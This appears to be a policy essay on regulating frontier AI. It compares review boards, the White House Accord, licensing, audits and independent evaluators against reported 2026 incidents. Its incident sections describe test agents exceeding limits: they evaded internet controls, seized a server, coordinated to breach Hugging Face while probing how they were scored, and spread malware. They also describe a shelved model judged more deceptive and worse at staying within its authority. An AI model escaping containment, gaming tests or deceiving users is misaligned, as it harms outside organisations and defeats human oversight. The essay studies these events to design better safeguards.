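Schuett and colleagues also warned that seemingly minor rules can make a board useless. If it meets twice a year, as Axon's did, it cannot respond to an emergency. If it needs a very large majority to act, it will usually do nothing. They thought no one should be able to remove board members for their decisions.

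### What the record of IRBs shows

IRBs often disagree about the same study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes how researchers sought approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The study qualified for quick review, but only ten sites gave it one. Of the rest, 31 sent it to the full board, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky.

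Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Staff spent about 4,680 hours seeking approval, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Most of the changes boards asked for were to the wording of consent forms, and two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

A delay of 286 days would hurt an AI developer far more, because it may have only a few months before competitors catch up. But some of the delay came from asking so many boards, and since 2020 the Common Rule has required most US studies at several sites to use a single IRB. An AI company would presumably also need only one board, but two companies with similar models could still get opposite decisions from their boards.

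Researchers also complain that boards review too much. Honeycutt and Weiss, in *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, object that simple surveys can get nearly as much scrutiny as dangerous experiments. Morris (2026), in *Panel Event (June 3 2026) on IRB Reform*, announced a Yale debate on a reform plan he wrote with two other professors, who share his frustration with the bureaucracy. An AI board might also review too much, especially if a chatbot's tone were easier to argue about than its knowledge of virology.

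It is harder to find out whether IRBs prevent harm. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies of American boards but little evidence about how well the boards protected people. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, recommended that the health department look into ways to measure this. A fair comparison would need similar studies done without review, most of which the rules forbid.

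The defenders' best argument is that much of a board's effect happens before it meets. A researcher who expects questions from a doctor, a lawyer and a member of the public may drop a dangerous idea without submitting it, and nobody would record that as a success for the IRB. The Tuskegee study went on for 40 years, and a board with an outside member would have had many chances to object. Even Honeycutt and Weiss say that the protections serve a vital purpose. The published evidence probably makes IRBs look worse than they are, because paperwork and delay are easier to count than injuries that never happened.

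### The device that did not exist

GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes an undercover test of the IRB system. Investigators invented companies, forged documents and made up a medical device, a gel to reduce scarring after surgery. They sent plans for a trial of the gel to three real IRBs that reviewed studies for a fee.

Two boards rejected the fake protocol. Someone at one of them called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", according to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, thought it "probably pretty safe" and approved it unanimously. GAO told Congress about the test in March 2009, and Coast announced in April that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

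The investigators also set up a fake IRB, and the health department accepted an assurance that relied on it. PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing* explains that this was easy because three OHRP employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, or roughly ten per employee every working day. Officials said they did not check whether the information in them was true.

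The government still inspects few boards. GAO reported in 2023 that OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged 133. A government that required review boards for AI would therefore also need staff to inspect them. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it could inspect every board each year, which would be impossible for the thousands of IRBs.

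### Whom does the board depend on?

The boards described so far have very different powers over a project.

| Board | Can it stop a project? | What happens if people ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| University IRB | Yes | The institution can lose federal research money |
| Jordan's AI committee | Yes | Not settled; Jordan raises the possibility of fines or prison for officials |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Only by holding up the grant | The researchers do not get the grant |
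| Stanford's proposed release board | No | Nothing, apart from criticism |
| Outside company board | Yes, if its contract says so | The company may have to pay for breaking the contract |
| Company board of employees | Only if managers agree | Members can complain or resign |

An internal board has a large advantage over an outside auditor because it can review a project while it is still an idea. It could ask a team to add safeguards before training a model or using it inside the company. The board would have to be selective, though. If a developer ran 2,000 experiments a year and the board spent two hours on each, it would need 4,000 hours. Reviewing only the riskiest 2 percent would take 80 hours, which is realistic even for busy people.

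But the members of an internal board have a lot to lose by voting to delay a release. If an employee on the board owns $5 million of the company's shares and delaying a model would reduce their value by 2 percent, the delay would cost her $100,000. Voting for it might also hurt her chances of promotion. University researchers judge their colleagues' work too, but few have that much money at stake. If the Common Rule's ban on conflicts of interest applied at an AI company, it might exclude nearly every employee who understood the model.

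A commercial board avoids that problem but has to keep its clients, much like an auditor paid by the developer. In medicine, GAO found that commercial boards reviewed 48 percent of research on new drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. The fake gel trial does not prove that fees make boards careless, since the two boards that rejected it also charged fees.

The GAO test does show the danger of letting a company try again after a rejection. Suppose each board has a two-in-three chance of rejecting a bad project, as the test might suggest, and the boards decide independently. A company that can ask only one board has a 33 percent chance of approval, while a company that can ask up to three has a 70 percent chance. The GAO's three boards are far too small a sample to give a reliable rejection rate, but whenever the rate is below 100 percent, a company that is rejected can improve its chances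 by asking another board. In 2002 the FDA considered making researchers tell a new board about earlier reviews, but it dropped the idea in 2006.

A law for AI could assign each developer to one board, or at least require developers to disclose every refusal by a board. It could also follow Jordan in leaving routine projects to the company's own board and sending the most dangerous ones to a federal committee. The weak point would be the internal board's choice of which projects to send, so federal officials would need to check a sample of those it kept.

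### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary arrangement similar to these boards. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign.

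Each company promised to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives both sets of reports and sees that the company acts on them.

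The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without their developers intending it. They apply during training, so they could catch a problem before release. But nobody needs the committee's permission to start training a model or release it.

The directors' committee is the part of the Accord most like an IRB, but it is much weaker. An IRB must include someone from outside the institution, and managers cannot overrule its refusal. The Accord does not specify how the committee should work or what it must do if an auditor finds a serious fault, as the National Law Review points out. Directors also have a duty to the company and its shareholders, who would lose money if the company held a model back.

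The outside auditor's job is equally vague. The Accord sets no qualifications, tests or independence rules, and does not require companies to publish the results. As in a compliance audit, a company with weak controls could pass if those controls worked as intended. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, so they will have a lot of influence over what counts as good practice.

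A signatory faces no legal penalty for ignoring the Accord. No agency supervises compliance, and Trump called the agreement only "morally binding". A company might still suffer if customers or the White House found out. If it falsely claimed in public to be following the Accord, it could also face a lawsuit under ordinary laws against deceiving customers or investors. But the Accord does not require anyone to tell the public that a company has fallen short.

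At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed that, besides hiring an outside auditor, they would form the internal team by 31 December and announce by then how they would put their controls in place, according to CNA. They also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any agreed minimum standards to check against.

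The Accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Congress could do that without much new bureaucracy, by naming an agency to receive the auditors' reports and penalising companies that had no auditor. To make the directors' committee something like an IRB, Congress would also have to require members independent of the company and forbid managers from releasing a model the committee had rejected.

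## At what point could each option have stopped the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The break-ins happened while the companies were testing how well the models could hack. None resulted from a public release, so a check just before release would have come at the wrong time to prevent them.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

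OpenAI tests hacking ability in environments that should have no open connection to the internet, and turns off some safeguards to measure what a model can really do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training. A model can therefore be more dangerous during a test than after its release.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the main attacker was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part. The table shows what happened before 11 July, when the agents first broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of some of these events only later.

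| Date | Event | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent tries to get round its lack of internet access | 64 |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and notices forbidden internet access | 46 |
| 27 June | A security alarm leads staff to the hacking tests; those on call advise that OpenAI need not stop them | 14 |
| 5 July | After a second alarm, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared server | 6 |
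| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests after fixing the weaknesses it has found | 4 |

The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet realise how much the agents were communicating. On 8 July the agents found another way onto the internet. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages and about 700 taking part in the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. By 13 July the agents had copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

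Hugging Face announced the attack first, on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

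### Six test runs at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day, it had found six runs in which its models had broken into three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

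Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic managed to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. A regulator with full power to stop the tests would not have known there was a reason to use it. Spot checks would probably not have helped either. An auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding one of the six. Checking beforehand whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been much easier, and Anthropic lists such a check among the precautions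 that could have prevented the incidents.

The misconfigured environment belonged to an outside tester, so officials licensing such testers would need to check how securely an applicant runs its tests, as well as whether it is skilled and independent.

### The Hugging Face attack under five designs

None of the five designs below applied to OpenAI in July, so this comparison is a judgment about what each would probably have done, not evidence that it would have worked.

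Officials who approve releases would not have examined the research model, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. They would have examined GPT-5.6, and the White House was reviewing that model when the agents took over the server. The administration reportedly gave its "green light" on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Nothing published suggests that the reviewers knew about the alarms.

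Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency information about a model's training and safety tests, according to MeriTalk. A reviewer might have asked about the June alarm. But the reviewer could only have blocked the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could have kept testing both models. Requiring approval for releases might even increase the danger from testing, because it gives developers a reason to run more hacking tests with safeguards turned off. Such tests are still worth running, but someone has to make sure the developer runs them safely.

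A licence covering development would have given officials a much earlier chance to intervene. Under a scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*, they would have examined OpenAI's security before training and inspected the model at set points during it. The first signs of trouble came from training runs in May. OpenAI later found that over one of these runs, its agents tried increasingly often to exploit the systems around them and were sometimes rewarded for it. An inspector who noticed this could have told the regulator, which could have halted the training and so dealt with a cause of the attack.

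But OpenAI discovered much of this pattern only when it searched its records after the attack. An inspector could have seen the full pattern during training only if the licence had required OpenAI to search its records at that stage. The licence would also have had to cover the research model. If OpenAI made that model by training an existing one further, a law that applied only to models built from scratch would not have covered it.

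An annual compliance audit would probably have come too late. An auditor who examined OpenAI's records on one randomly chosen day of the year would have had about a one-in-eight chance of arriving in the 46 days between the sighting in late May and the break-in. She would have checked whether OpenAI followed its safety framework, which might barely have covered shared servers. Even under rules like those in Illinois, neither she nor the officials who received her report could have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests.

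An auditor would be more useful afterwards. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. An auditor could check how often they comply.

Continuous assessment by an IVO would have covered the relevant period, since the FRONTIER Act applies to internal use. If an IVO had learned of the alarm on 27 June and concluded that day that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, it would have had until 4 July to send a supplemental report to the company and the Under Secretary. OpenAI would then have had until 11 July, the day of the break-in, to reply.

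The bill's 72-hour emergency referral would have reached the Commerce Secretary sooner, by 30 June. He could have stopped the tests only if he believed a catastrophe was imminent. Agents exchanging messages on a test server would hardly have looked like a threat to more than 50 lives or $1 billion of property. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused harm on that scale.

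These are maximum times, and an IVO with people on site could have gone straight to the staff on call and argued for stopping the tests. The staff might have taken it more seriously than a junior employee. But the IVO might also have agreed with the staff, who knew about the messages and still thought the tests could continue.

An IVO would also have needed to hear about the alarm. METR and Redwood Research tested a similar arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July, each sending one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had escorts on site. Two people cannot watch tens of thousands of agents, so an IVO would depend on the company's own monitoring. A rule that sent every serious alarm to the IVO automatically might help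 more than placing another of its researchers in the office.

The same pilot shows why the IVO should report directly to the government, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI received 61 pages, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

An internal review board could have asked, before the tests began, what would happen if the agents got out. Its best opportunity was just before 7 July. OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over a server, and waiting another week to restart the tests would have done it fairly little harm. A board with the powers of an IRB could have immediately refused permission.

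Whether a new board would have stopped the restart depends on whether it knew what had happened. OpenAI already had a safety advisory group of employees and a safety committee of directors, but its account of the restart mentions neither. If responders had told the new board only that they had fixed a broken server, it would probably have approved the restart too.

OpenAI claims in hindsight that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, staff would have had time to stop the tests, but there would not have been time to exchange reports with Washington. Outsiders would do more good by deciding in advance which alarms must stop a test and then checking that the company complies.

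A later incident shows that fast detection does not guarantee a fast stop. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got onto the internet despite controls meant to keep it offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

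The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after strengthening its defences. OpenAI itself decided that the new defences were good enough, whereas a licensing authority could have asked to see the evidence before training resumed. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so a regulator would have had many incidents to ask about.

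### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, whose names are not public.

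The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI had also trained its research model to be persistent, and the July attack showed that persistence can be dangerous. A company that sells persistent agents has a commercial interest in how it makes this trade-off, though in this case it chose caution.

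A release approval agency would have had nothing to block in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI scrapped the release. It could have affected the release of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI put out in early September. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested that model before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed an unauthorised attack by tampering with software that others rely on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent.

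The institute tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation, so releasing it with safeguards could still have been reasonable. But outsiders cannot tell why GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's standard and GPT-6.1 Astra did not. An approval agency would have needed a reason for treating the two models differently, and ideally would have published it.

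A developer licence would have mattered after OpenAI decided to cancel the GPT-6.1 Astra launch. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company plans to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model. A regulator could have set conditions for that work. Shelving a model does not make it harmless, since the research model that attacked Hugging Face was never going to be released either.

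A compliance auditor could have checked, months later, whether OpenAI applied its own rules to both models. An IVO could have seen the test results while OpenAI was still deciding, and given the government an independent view of them. An internal review board would have changed the least, because OpenAI's own staff stopped the release anyway. But managers would have found the board's refusal harder to reverse.

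The decision shows that a developer can stop a planned release, even just before its annual conference for software developers. It is weak evidence about what developers usually do, because the public may never hear about a model that did as badly in internal tests as the shelved one but still went on sale.

### Who can order a stop, and when?

The table covers both incidents at the companies and ordinary releases.

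| Design | Training | Internal use | Release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company, unless the law counts internal use as deployment | The agency | The agency, if it can withdraw approval |
| Licence covering development | The regulator | The regulator, if the licence covers internal use | The regulator, by suspending the licence | The regulator, by suspending the licence |
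| Annual compliance audit | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Continuous assessment by an IVO under the FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | The same | The same | The same |
| Internal review board with binding powers | The board | The board | The board | The board, if managers carry out its decision |

The internal board has the widest formal powers, but unless a law protects the board, those powers last only as long as the company respects them.

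### Licensing the company and its auditors

A government could combine the designs. It could require a developer to hold a licence to train frontier models and use them internally, have a licensed IVO examine the developer continuously, and let a regulator stop a test or a release. The licence might require the developer to keep agents under test off the internet and to tell the IVO about every serious alarm.

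On 27 June, OpenAI would then have had to report the alarm to its IVO, which could have told the regulator that the test environment was leaking. The regulator could have paused the tests because OpenAI was breaking a condition of its licence, without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. That power would remove the IVO's main weakness, which is that a developer can ignore its advice. The regulator would need fewer experts of its own, and neither it nor the IVO would have to wait for a release before acting.

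Several proposals combine some of these elements. Anthropic's draft bill would use registered evaluators and let a federal judge halt a model. But the judge could act only against a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, so the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules that cover development as well as deployment.

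Nat Purser of AVERI wants every frontier developer to be audited, and told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). If she is right, a regulator will depend more and more on the few organisations that can still oversee the most powerful models.

That dependence weakens the combined system. Suppose an IVO and the regulator's own staff would each miss 20 percent of dangerous tests. If they work independently, only 4 percent will be missed by both. If the regulator just reads the IVO's report, the figure stays at 20 percent, even though two organisations have signed off. Each may also take less care because it expects the other to catch its mistakes.

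Independent checks bring more false alarms. If each body would wrongly stop 10 percent of harmless tests, and either can order a stop, developers would lose about 19 percent of those tests. Requiring both to agree would avoid most of these losses but would let a larger number of dangerous tests go ahead.

With two licensing systems, the government could also put pressure on a company in two ways, by threatening its licence or by quietly threatening its auditor's. In June 2026 officials had to stretch export rules to restrict Anthropic's models. An IVO that feared for its business might write what officials wanted. Putting the two licensing decisions in separate agencies and letting companies and IVOs appeal to a court would make such pressure harder to apply.

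A newcomer would also have to get its own licence and find a licensed IVO with room for another client. If an IVO lost its licence, the regulator would have to either halt the work of that IVO's clients or waive the rules.

Lawmakers could reduce the cost of false alarms by making it easier to pause a test than to block a product. Suppose a three-day pause costs a developer $3 million and would prevent an escape that costs other people $300 million. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 1 percent. Lawmakers could let an IVO order a short pause but allow only the government, subject to court review, to keep a model off the market. The argument against letting an IVO veto releases is weaker for short pauses, because a developer loses less from three days without testing than from three months without sales.
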